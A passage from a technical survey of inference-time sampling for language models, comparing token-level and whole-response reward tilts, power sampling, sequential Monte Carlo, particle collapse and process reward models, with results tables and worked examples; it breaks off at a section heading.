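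This may also be why the distortion has mattered less in models trained on human feedback, which tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) used sampling methods to trade reward against log-probability under the model as it was before that training. They found that local versions of these methods were close enough to the global ones to control the trade-off in practice.

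### A reward tilt on short responses

Hamidieh and colleagues tested a tilt towards rewards other than log-probability. They trained new models on combinations of two or more rewards to check the predictions of their decoder, PoEM. In September 2026 they reported the effect of correcting PoEM's token-level distribution to the whole-sequence one. They sampled 64 responses of 96 tokens to each of 16 prompts from models based on Qwen3-0.6B, then reweighted the responses by their local normalizers. The table gives the change in reward in standard deviations. Its last two columns give the KL divergence of the retrained model from each distribution, as a fraction of its divergence from the base model, so a lower value means a closer match.

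| Rewards combined | Strength of the tilt | KL between the two (nats) | Change in reward | Token-level distance | Whole-sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

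The correction hardly changed the reward. It moved the distribution away from the retrained model in all six settings, and the change was significant in five. In the last row, the uneven weights reduced the effective sample size from 64 responses to about 7, so that estimate is rough.

The result for the reward is unsurprising because these rewards, which include vocabulary diversity, readability and formality, build up throughout a text and seldom depend on one early decision. This is close to the case in which local and global tilts agree. As for the distance, the retrained model had only 28 steps of reinforcement learning, which may not be enough to reach the exact tilt. A correction towards the exact tilt can then lead away from the model that training produces. The local rule was the better choice here for predicting the outcome of training.

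### More correct solutions, worse votes

Whole-sequence sharpening can also hurt when a system combines several responses, commonly by taking the most frequent answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight ordinary responses per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They weighted each response's vote by its probability cubed, which makes the weighted pool an estimate of the power distribution with α = 4.

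The weighted vote did worse than an equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest loss was on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, where Nemotron-4B's score fell by 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%. Taking the first response would have scored 21.5%. The two gains, of 1.8 and 1.4 points, were both on a programming benchmark. In a setting the paper treats as representative, the weight on correct solutions rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from 13.2 points ahead of the leading wrong answer to 7.2 points behind it.

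A small example shows how a single draw can become more accurate while a vote over many draws goes from right to wrong. Suppose three different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.12, and one wrong solution has probability 0.17. The other 0.47 is spread over 47 solutions with probability 0.01 each, all with different wrong answers. The correct answer wins the vote by 36% to 17%. Raising every probability to the fourth power and renormalizing nearly eliminates the 47 rare solutions. A single draw is now correct 43% of the time, up from 36%, but the one wrong solution has 57% and wins the vote.

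Yang and colleagues call this a coverage mismatch, because the power distribution weights each solution according to its own probability, whereas a vote depends on the combined support for an answer. They add that the usual check on diversity, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, cannot detect the mismatch because, for a given question, it depends only on the total probability of correct solutions. Power-SMC reached about 98% on this measure with 16 samples on MATH500, but that is only weak evidence of how accurate a vote among its samples would be.

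Their other explanation is a dose mismatch, meaning that the same α changes the distribution by very different amounts on different problems. With α = 4, a response whose log-probability is 1 nat higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight, and one that is 10 nats higher gets about 10¹³ times. For α near 1, the KL divergence from the base model is roughly (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability, which differs from problem to problem. On a problem with widely spread log-probabilities, the weighted vote effectively picks the most likely of the eight responses.

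This also limits what we can conclude about real power sampling from the 18.5-point loss. If nearly all the weight falls on one of eight responses, the pool is a poor estimate of the power distribution. Yang and colleagues found that weighting the candidates from one Power-SMC run gave the same answer as a vote over eight separate runs on 99.6% of 1,118 questions. But those candidates had already been steered towards the power distribution, unlike the ordinary samples in the main experiment. They also didn't test votes over token-level low-temperature samples, so the loss is evidence against strong sharpening before a vote, but it doesn't show whether local sharpening would do better.

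Their remedy is a much milder tilt. It bases each vote's weight on the response's rank among the eight instead of its log-probability, and the weight levels off near the top, so no vote can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another. This method beat an equal vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one, and lost by at most 1.0 point in the other three.

### Why the results disagree

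Length accounts for part of the disagreement. A whole-sequence target based on probability favours short texts. This bias hurt global decoding in the open-ended experiments but had no effect once Kempton and Burrell fixed the length. Longer responses also give the local normalizers more chances to diverge. The token limit was 2,000 or more in the reasoning experiments but only 96 in the PoEM test.

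The studies also have different goals. Finding a single correct answer, resembling human writing, matching a retrained model and producing a reliable vote each require a different distribution, and the whole-sequence tilt is optimal only for its own objective. Whether it helps with any of these goals depends on how well the score tracks that goal. Log-probability is a fairly good guide to correctness on MATH500, where the whole-sequence samplers gained most, but a poor guide to whether open-ended text resembles human writing.

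Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, and the clearest gains come from sharpening. None of these experiments compares a token-level tilt with a whole-response tilt for a learned reward model on long responses, or for an agent's complete run.

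## How does sequential Monte Carlo correct local choices toward the whole-response target?

Importance sampling generates complete responses with the local rule, weights them by their local normalizers, and then draws one by weight. It usually fails for long responses because a single response tends to get nearly all the weight, which wastes the computation spent on the others. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the same weights during generation, so it can drop low-weight partial responses early and extend higher-weight ones instead. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed using SMC to impose constraints on a language model's text.

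### One round of the algorithm

SMC keeps N partial responses, called particles. The user chooses a proposal q, which is the distribution that supplies the next token, and an intermediate target γ_t for each length t. The target has the form

γ_t(y_{≤t}) = π_ref(y_{≤t}) · ψ_t(y_{≤t}),

where ψ_t is a positive score for the text so far. At the end, ψ_T must be exp(r/β), so the final target is the whole-response tilt without its constant Z. Each round has four steps:

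1. Extend every particle with a token, or a block of tokens, drawn from q.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by γ_t(y_{≤t}) / [γ_{t−1}(y_{<t}) · q(y_t | y_{<t})]. If the proposal is the base model, this is just ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}, the new score divided by the old one.
3. Compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.
4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, such as N/2, resample: draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each the average weight.

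After the last round, SMC returns one finished particle, again with probability proportional to weight.

Suppose four particles have weights 8, 1, 1 and 0. The effective sample size is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 100/66, or about 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2 and triggers resampling. Each of the four draws picks the first particle with probability 0.8, so it gets 3.2 copies on average. The particle with weight 0 disappears, and each resampled particle gets a weight of 2.5. If the draws are independent, there is a 41% chance that all four are copies of the first particle. Azizi and colleagues use systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly from one random starting point. Here it gives the first particle three copies 80% of the time and four copies 20% of the time. The copies then continue with different random tokens but share the same beginning. This loss of diversity is a serious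 weakness of the method.

### Why the intermediate scores cancel

If a particle goes through all T rounds without resampling, its weight is a product of ratios. Each intermediate target γ_t appears in one round's numerator and the next round's denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the final target divided by the probability that the proposal generated the response. Multiplying the weight by that probability gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), whatever the intermediate scores were.

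Resampling preserves each particle's weight on average. If the weights add up to W, a particle with weight w gets N·w/W copies on average, each with weight W/N, so its expected total weight is still w. In the example, 3.2 copies with a weight of 2.5 add up to the original 8. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use this property in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* to estimate the constant Z. Their estimate is right on average for any intermediate targets and any proposal that can produce every response. SMC returns only an approximate draw from the tilt, because dividing by the total weight of a finite population introduces a bias, which disappears as N grows.

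Later weights can correct an early error, as in the earlier example of the tokens a and b, where a earns the high reward with probability 0.1. Suppose the proposal is the base model and the intermediate scores are the average-reward weights, 1.49 for a and 2.72 for b. After resampling, about 35% of a large population begins with a, instead of the target's 70%. In the next round, a particle that began with a gets a weight of e⁴/1.49 = 36.6 if it earns the high reward and 0.67 if it does not, while every particle that began with b gets a weight of 1. The weights of the particles that began with a average 4.26, which is the local normalizer after a, and this raises their share to 70%.

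The correction depends on a few particles with large weights, and a small population often contains none. With four particles, the chance that at least one gets the high reward is about 14%.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a bound on how many particles are enough. For SMC that draws from the base model and resamples at every step, they prove that

error ≤ √(H² · C · (D + 1) / N).

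The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that SMC and the true target give to any event. H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which the exact rule raises the probability of any single step, and D measures how far the intermediate targets are from the ideal ones. With 20 steps, C = 2 and perfect scores, the bound falls to 0.1 at 80,000 particles. Language-model experiments typically use between 10 and 64, so the bound is more useful for identifying what affects the error than for choosing N. In one test, the target was the same model's output under a different prompt, so the exact target was available. Both the size of the changes at each step and the accuracy of the scores predicted SMC's error.

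Golowich and colleagues also show that even with perfect scores, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as √H, because each particle's survival depends on which others happen to be in the population. The method described earlier for a known V avoids this problem by accepting or rejecting each extension separately.

### The ideal score and the best proposal

The final target does not depend on the intermediate scores, but the number of particles needed does. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lookahead value V, which they call the optimal twist function, is the ideal score because it gives every beginning its correct share from the start. In the example, 70% of a large population begins with *a* after the first round, and later rounds don't need to correct this share. If the proposal also follows the exact next-token rule, all the weights are equal and one particle is enough.

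Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, give another reason to prefer V. A particle's weight partway through is in effect a prediction of its final weight. They prove that the weight based on the lookahead value equals the average final weight over all the ways the proposal could continue the text, which makes it the best prediction in mean squared error. They compare it with a prefix-only weight, which uses only the probabilities and rewards of the text so far and implicitly sets the value of every future to 1. The prefix-only weight's extra error grows as the true value of the future moves further from 1.

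In practice SMC has to use an estimate of V, and *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* analyses how good the estimate has to be. It measures this by the Bellman error, the mismatch between the score of a partial response and the base model's average score one step later. If this error is at most of order 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation SMC needs grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially.

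Choosing the proposal is easier. Zhao and colleagues prove that, once the intermediate scores are fixed, the variance of a single round's weights is lowest when the proposal is the base model multiplied by the new score and renormalized over the vocabulary. This proposal is a token-level tilt, so by this measure the local rule is the best way to draw the next token in SMC. Its normalizers supply the weights that correct it.

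Power-SMC's final target is the power distribution, and its intermediate target is the probability of the text so far raised to the power α. Let p(v) be the base model's probability for the next token v. Drawing v from a proposal q multiplies the weight by p(v)^α / q(v). The mean of this factor is Σ p(v)^α for every q, but its variance depends on q. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that ignore future tokens, only q(v) proportional to p(v)^α eliminates the variance, which means sampling at temperature 1/α.

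The remaining weight, Σ p(v)^α, depends on the text so far. It is large when the model puts most of its probability on one next token and small when it spreads probability over several. In Karan and Du's two-token example, the second round's weights are 1 after a and 0.5 after b, the same factors that Ji and colleagues estimate by looking ahead. These weights raise the share of a from 38% to the required 55%. But the correction comes one round late, because a prefix-only target includes the uncertainty after b only once the particle has reached b.

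Because the intermediate targets can be chosen freely, Power-SMC can also raise α gradually without changing its final target. Each increase multiplies a particle's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the amount of the increase, and together the increases bring the exponent to the full α. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 76.2% with this schedule and 74.0% with the full α applied from the start. Turning off resampling reduced accuracy to 72.6%.

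### Correcting a grammar constraint

The clearest measurement of what the weights add comes from constrained generation, where the output must follow the rules of a formal language. The usual approach excludes forbidden tokens and renormalizes at every step, which is a local tilt. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this local rule as the proposal. It weights the particles by the rule's normalizers and by checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as executing unfinished code on a test case. The table shows results with 10 particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecule synthesis, where they measure how closely the molecules resemble drugs, from 0 to 1.

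| Task | Base model | Local grammar rule | Local rule with weights | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecule synthesis | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Data-science code | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |

(Data-science code had no grammar constraint, because the base model already wrote valid Python reliably.)

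Comparing the third and fourth columns shows that changing from the local to the global target adds about 0.04 on two tasks and nothing on goal inference. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that the local rule distorts less in these tasks than in ordinary prose. Most of the improvement under full SMC comes from resampling and from the checks that take more computation. Resampling also saves computation. On three of the four tasks, full SMC did at least as well as a method that weighted only finished responses and used ten times as many particles.

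### Filters that weight by raw step scores

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, applied the same idea to reasoning, with a process reward model as the score. Their particle filter extends every particle by one reasoning step, scores it and resamples. With 64 responses per problem, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 from 49.9% for a single greedy answer to 74.4%. Best-of-n scored 58.6%, and a form of beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial answers instead of sampling among them, scored 65.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 87.0% with the filter, up from 79.6% for a single answer and equal to OpenAI's much larger o1-preview. The beam search needed 4 to 16 times as many responses to match the filter. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the filter solved only one or two more problems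 than the beam search with each model.

These gains do not show that the filter samples from the tilt by final reward. The pseudocode copies particles with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their current score and never divides by the previous score, so nothing cancels. If s_t is the score after step t, the final population represents

π_ref(y) · exp(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T),

whereas the tilt by final reward at β = 1 contains only exp(s_T). In the example with a and b, weighting by exp(score/β) in both rounds without dividing gives a a final share of 56%, and more particles do not bring it closer to 70%.

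Puri and colleagues' stated target is the base model's probability multiplied by the scores of all the steps, rather than the final-reward tilt. It represents a response whose every step the reward model accepts. This makes sense if each score reflects only its own step. However, the version that worked best in their tests gives the reward model the whole partial answer each time, so the first step can affect every later score and be counted many times. Repeated rounds also strengthen the tilt. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, one round can favour one particle over another by a factor of at most e, but 20 rounds can favour it by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

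### Adding lookahead

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested whether lookahead helps in practice, without training a model for this. Like Puri and colleagues, they use a target that multiplies rewards from successive parts of the response. Their baseline is a prefix-only SMC sampler modelled on Lew and colleagues' sampler, with the same rewards and the same number of particles (16). The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

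| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Prefix-only SMC | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| SMC with lookahead moves | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |

The method with lookahead beat the prefix-only sampler on all three tasks with all three models, by 2.6 to 15.3 points. The comparison with ordinary sampling is less informative, because on HumanEval the reward comes from running unit tests, and the 32.9% score for ordinary sampling is about half what Azizi and colleagues measured for the same model.

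The paper attributes the improvement over prefix-only SMC to lookahead, but some of the gain could come from regeneration itself. The tested algorithm still uses prefix-only weights to decide which particles to copy. It then regenerates the last block of low-reward copies and accepts or rejects each new version partly by lookahead, which compares sampled continuations of the old and new versions. Extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, since on 82 HumanEval problems the prefix-only sampler stopped improving at about 73% however many particles it had, while the full method reached 94%. Testing a version that regenerates blocks without lookahead would separate the two effects.

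The two stages also target different distributions. The weights target low-temperature probabilities multiplied by the rewards, while the regeneration step targets the power distribution multiplied by the rewards. The cancellation argument therefore does not guarantee that the combined algorithm converges to either distribution.

Getting closer to the target may not make answers more accurate. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with a process reward model on MATH500 and found it at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of individual problems. They then made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten problems and estimated how far the intermediate targets were from the ideal ones. Settings with targets further from the ideal often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, even though they also remove some beginnings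 that would have led to correct answers. Sampling from the tilted distribution requires keeping all of those beginnings in proportion, but a problem can still be solved if only one survives.

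## Why do the candidates in sequential Monte Carlo collapse onto one early beginning?

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct an early mistake only while some particle still has a different beginning. Resampling removes beginnings and cannot restore them, so in long outputs the surviving particles often share their opening steps, which later weights can no longer change.

Particle degeneracy, the loss of diversity in the population, has two causes. The weights can become so uneven that one particle gets nearly all the copies, or repeated resampling can leave all the particles with one common ancestor even though their weights are equal. Premature commitment is a separate problem in which the scores strongly favor the wrong unfinished texts, so the sampler discards beginnings that would have ended well. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others, and the effective sample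 size, the usual warning sign, detects only uneven weights.

### Why the weights drift apart

Even with the best proposal, the weights in Power-SMC drift apart, because each token multiplies a particle's weight by the sum of p(v)^α over the possible next tokens v, and this sum is smaller where the model is less certain. Azizi and colleagues show that, without resampling, the log of a particle's final weight is

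−(α − 1) · (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T),

where H_t is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution at step t, a measure of uncertainty that generalizes ordinary entropy. A particle that passes through many uncertain points therefore loses weight to one with more predictable text.

Suppose one particle's next token has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another's has 0.5 and 0.5. At α = 4, the sums of these probabilities raised to the power α are 0.656 and 0.125, so this one token changes the ratio of the particles' weights by a factor of 5.2. Ten such tokens change it by a factor of about 16 million. At α = 1.5, ten such tokens would change it by a factor of only 9.5.

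Raising the exponent gradually therefore helps. Azizi and colleagues varied the number of tokens over which α rises from 1 to 4, using 64 particles and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and the table shows their results. The sampler first checks the weights after 64 tokens.

| Tokens until full α | Effective sample size at first check | Particles with descendants after a resampling | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
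| 0 | 14.5 | 10 | 74.0 |
| 50 | 19.0 | 12 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 14 | 76.2 |
| 200 | 35.5 | 18 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 48.0 | 21 | 75.4 |

Raising α more slowly keeps more candidates alive, but accuracy stops improving once the rise takes longer than 100 tokens. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the weights then stay too flat for too long to separate good approaches from bad ones. The last three accuracies differ by at most four problems out of 500, so the best length is uncertain. Even with the 100-token schedule, only 14 of the 64 candidates have descendants after a resampling, on average. Once α reaches its full value, every uncertain token again counts in full.

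### Shared ancestry without any bad scores

Beginnings also disappear when the scores carry no information. Suppose 16 particles have equal weights, and multinomial resampling draws each new particle's parent independently at random. A given particle gets no copies with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%. As Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, one such resampling leaves an average of 10.3 of the 16 lineages, while the effective sample size stays at its maximum of 16.

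The effect of many resamplings is easiest to calculate backwards in time. Two particles have the same parent with probability 1/16. If the population's ancestry has narrowed to k lineages, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so the next merger takes about 32/(k(k − 1)) resamplings. Adding up these waiting times from k = 16 down to k = 2 gives

32 · (1 − 1/16) = 30.

After about 30 resamplings on average, all 16 particles descend from a single one. For N particles, this takes an average of 2(N − 1) resamplings. With 16 particles, the number of ancestors falls to four after about 6 resamplings and to two after about 14, and the last two lineages take another 16 to merge.

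The merger rates come from Kingman's coalescent, a population genetics model of family trees described in *Inference in Kingman's Coalescent with Particle Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method* (2013). *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) gives conditions under which the ancestry of SMC particles follows this model as the population grows. The model allows only two lineages to merge at a time, but larger mergers also occur among 16 particles, which brings the true average slightly below 30.

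With equal weights, every beginning has the same chance of surviving, so over many runs the survivors are a fair sample of what the base model would have written. But information that arrives later cannot change which beginning survived. In the earlier example, the base model begins with *a* half of the time, while the whole-response tilt requires 70%. If 16 particles go through several dozen uninformative resamplings before the scores contain any information about the reward, usually only one of the two beginnings is left. The sampler then returns *a* in about half of its runs, so the first token is hardly tilted.

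The final candidates can still look different. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) compares the family tree to a trunk with a crown, because all the candidates share one early history and branch only in recent steps. For a language model, this could mean 16 responses with different last paragraphs but the same plan.

Real weights are uneven, which speeds up the loss. In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed a sampler for models that start from a row of blanks and fill in several positions at a time. The sampler weights each particle by the model's confidence in the particle's accepted tokens. Ahmadi and colleagues ran it with 16 particles on GSM8K and found that an average of 5.2 original particles still had descendants with LLaDA-1.5, and 1.1 with Dream-7B. A single resampling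 left 9.1 to 11.7 particles without copies, compared with 5.7 under equal weights.

### Confident scores for unfinished reasoning

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that particle filters for reasoning collapse because process reward models are overconfident early on. On 128 problems from MATH500, they compared the scores of partial solutions 1,000 tokens long with the estimated probability that the full solution would be correct. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker reward model was further off than a stronger one. On AIME 2024, the resampling weights became very uneven within the first steps.

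The collapse happens because the particles' scores differ more than their real prospects do. Inflated scores alone would not cause it, because the filter copies particles in proportion to their scores, so doubling every score would change nothing. Giannone and colleagues also found that runs with a higher effective sample size succeeded more often. Their tests of remedies are more informative than this correlation, which is weak evidence for their diagnosis. On an easy problem, most partial solutions may score well, which makes the weights even and success likely.

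Their main remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the weights when they become too uneven. During the first half of the steps, whenever the effective sample size (ESS) is below N/2, the algorithm calculates a temperature

(1 − t/T) · N/ESS,

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. It uses 1 if the result is smaller. It then divides the logarithm of each score by this temperature and recomputes the weights.

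Giannone and colleagues illustrate collapse with four particles whose weights are 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The effective sample size is 1.08, so the temperature near the start is about 3.7, which flattens the weights to about 0.52, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15. On average, the leading particle then gets about two of the four copies instead of nearly all of them. Halfway through, the temperature would be only 1.8, and the leading particle's weight would be 0.77.

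An exact sampler that copied a particle with probability 0.15 although its weight was 0.01 would have to give the copy a correspondingly small weight afterwards. The pseudocode for entropic annealing contains no such correction, so the final distribution is no longer the one that the original weights define. The annealing makes the early part of the tilt milder, which is sensible if the early scores are unreliable.

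The second technique, look-ahead modulation, samples one further reasoning step for each particle and scores it. The algorithm multiplies the particle's weight by this score, resamples, and discards the extra step. The score is a substitute for the lookahead value that takes much less computation. It comes from the same reward model, so it cannot correct a scoring error that persists into the next step.

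The table compares the ordinary particle filter with the new methods on AIME. Each figure is the average accuracy in percent over populations of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles, with five runs each. The same 7-billion-parameter process reward model guided all the generators and selected the final answers.

| Model | AIME 2024: filter | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead | AIME 2025: filter | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
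|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 11.2 | – | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 21.0 | – | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Annealing helped in six of the eight comparisons, and adding look-ahead improved on annealing in all four cases. The largest gain, 5.3 points, amounts to fewer than two of a year's 30 problems. Results on easier benchmarks were mixed. MATH500 accuracy rose from 60.3% to 66.3% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 70.5% to 71.3% with the 7B model, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from the resampling method, since the pseudocode uses multinomial resampling for the ordinary filter and a less random method for the new one.

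Annealing helped more when answers could be longer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9% on AIME 2025 with annealing and 20.0% without it. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the scores were 38.9% and 26.6%. This fits the diagnosis, since committing early to one beginning can do more harm in a longer answer. The ordinary filter also tended to settle on shorter answers.

In Giannone and colleagues' own averages, their method helps most with many particles, although they state that it helps most with few. When they weighted the AIME results towards small or large populations, the gain from annealing was bigger with the large-population weighting in all eight comparisons. A likely reason is that flattening the weights of two or four particles preserves very few alternatives. With 32 particles and Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, annealing took 37% longer than the ordinary filter, and adding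 look-ahead took 53% longer. Look-ahead can still save computation, because in that setting it performed nearly as well with 8 particles as annealing alone did with 32.

### Other ways to keep beginnings alive

The simplest way to limit the collapse is to resample less often. When Azizi and colleagues resampled at every check, responses went through an average of 19.5 resamplings and accuracy was 75.2%. Resampling only when the effective sample size fell below half of the 64 particles reduced the average to 7 and raised accuracy to 76.2%. Waiting until it fell below a quarter reduced accuracy to 74.6%. By then the weights were so uneven that a resampling left only 8 particles with descendants, compared with 13 at the higher threshold. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) explains that without resampling no ancestry is lost, but the variance of the estimates usually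 grows exponentially with length.

Better resampling rules add almost no computation. Systematic resampling, which spaces its draws evenly, keeps every particle when the weights are equal, so the 30-resampling calculation does not apply to it. It still deletes low-weight particles. With 32 particles, one with a tenth of the average weight has a 10% chance of surviving.

Chopthin is gentler because it lets the weights stay unequal, only keeping the ratio between the largest and smallest below a limit. It splits the heaviest particles, leaves the middle ones alone, and either removes each light particle or keeps it with a somewhat higher weight. The sampler carries the unequal weights forward, which preserves the target on average. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) adds this rule to Power-SMC and tests three models on five benchmarks with 32 particles.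 The share of problems for which at least one particle was correct rose in 13 of 15 settings.

A sampler that picks its answer by weight is unlikely to pick a correct particle with a low weight, even if that particle survives. The paper therefore merges identical responses and takes a vote among those that remain. The complete method matched or beat Power-SMC in 14 of 15 settings, by up to 10.6 points, and the paper attributes the gain in accuracy to the vote. The method is therefore better for finding correct answers, but the voted answer is no longer a draw from the power distribution.

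Even Chopthin will almost certainly delete a particle whose weight has fallen thousands of times below the maximum. In their work on diffusion models, Ahmadi and colleagues add a floor that raises every weight to at least 1/N of the largest before resampling. With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, Chopthin and the floor together increased the number of surviving lineages from 5.2 to 10.0. In all 12 settings tested, the chance that at least one particle was correct rose, by 1.8 to 25.6 points. The floor needs no extra model calls, but it distorts the target. With 16 particles, it can move up to 48% of the total weight to the particles it raises, although in their runs it moved roughly a tenth of that.

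Rejuvenation moves create new variety instead of preserving the old. The regeneration step of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues restores variety only near the end of the text, because changing the first step means rewriting everything after it. It also needs extra sampled continuations for every proposed change. Karan and Du's sampler can revise any position, but Azizi and colleagues calculate that it generates about 83 times as many tokens as an ordinary response when the text has 2,048 tokens, with blocks of 64 and ten revisions per block.

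Adding particles reduces both forms of degeneracy, but the computation grows in proportion. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) ran Power-SMC on MATH500 with 8 and with 64 particles. They sorted the problems into thirds by an uncertainty estimate from the 8-particle run. Over three repetitions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 8 to 64 particles changed average accuracy by −0.6 points on the most certain third, +2.4 on the middle third and +2.6 on the least certain. It therefore makes sense to add particles selectively. Using 64 particles only for the most uncertain 60% of problems gave the same average accuracy as using 64 for all, with 27.5% fewer particles in total.

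### How many particles a given length needs

The ancestry calculation gives a rough estimate of how many particles are needed when resampling is multinomial and the scores are uninformative. After t resamplings, about 2N/(t + 2) ancestors remain, so keeping k of them requires about k(t + 2)/2 particles. Keeping four beginnings through 30 resamplings takes about 64 particles, and keeping four through 300, the maximum number of steps in the experiments of Giannone and colleagues, takes about 600. The number of particles needed grows in proportion to the number of resamplings, and each particle also gets longer. If the sampler resamples at regular intervals, total computation therefore grows with the square of the length.

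Accuracy over whole texts may require more particles. *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) reports that the error for complete paths typically grows at least quadratically with time. For scores of a given quality, Golowich and colleagues guarantee a fixed error if the number of particles grows with the square of the number of steps. Their lower limit on the number of particles needed with perfect scores grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

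These results concern different goals, so they do not conflict. If the scores are perfect, every beginning gets its correct share immediately, and the sampler can lose the alternatives without harm. If the early scores may be wrong, the sampler needs to keep the alternatives until better information arrives, and the linear requirement applies. Many practical samplers fall well short of that requirement for long outputs, so they depend heavily on the quality of the early scores.

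### One confident answer from a collapsed population

A sampler meant to draw from a mild tilt can behave like a greedy search. In the example with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, multinomial resampling makes all four particles copies of the first one 85% of the time, which is the same result as taking the highest early score. If that score was too high, the true tilt might have given the other three beginnings a large share. After resampling, though, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is back at 4, so the sampler's usual diagnostics don't show that the other beginnings are gone. The method of Luo and colleagues also ends with a greedy choice, because it returns the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one at random.

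The number of particles, N, limits how much the probability of a first step can increase. If the particles come from the base model, the output's first step must be one of N samples from that model, so no first step can become more than N times as likely as under the base model. With 64 particles, this limit still allows a large change, and later steps can add further changes.

Agreement among the particles is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that 32 particles at α = 4 gave an average of only 1.3 different answers per problem on MATH500. They also scored how well agreement separates correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.83 at α = 1.5 to about 0.70 at α = 4 and 0.60 at α = 8. They argue that particles with shared ancestors are not independent, which suppresses the disagreement that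 would point to an error. A larger α also concentrates the target on fewer answers, so shared ancestry is probably not the only cause.

The model's uncertainty while generating the particles gives a better warning. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues sum a version of the Rényi entropy of the next-token distributions over the whole response, which needs no extra model calls. This sum scored 0.85 at α = 4. Withholding answers to the 20% of problems with the highest sums raised accuracy on the answered problems from 75.8% to 86.0%.

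## What happens when the scores of partial responses are wrong?

Token-level tilting and sequential Monte Carlo both rely on scores for unfinished text, and learned scores always contain errors. Even small errors at each token can add up over a long response and lead far from the target. A sampler that can delete tokens avoids this build-up if the errors are bounded and the final reward is exact. If the final reward also has errors, a better sampler only reproduces those errors more accurately.

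### A small error at every token

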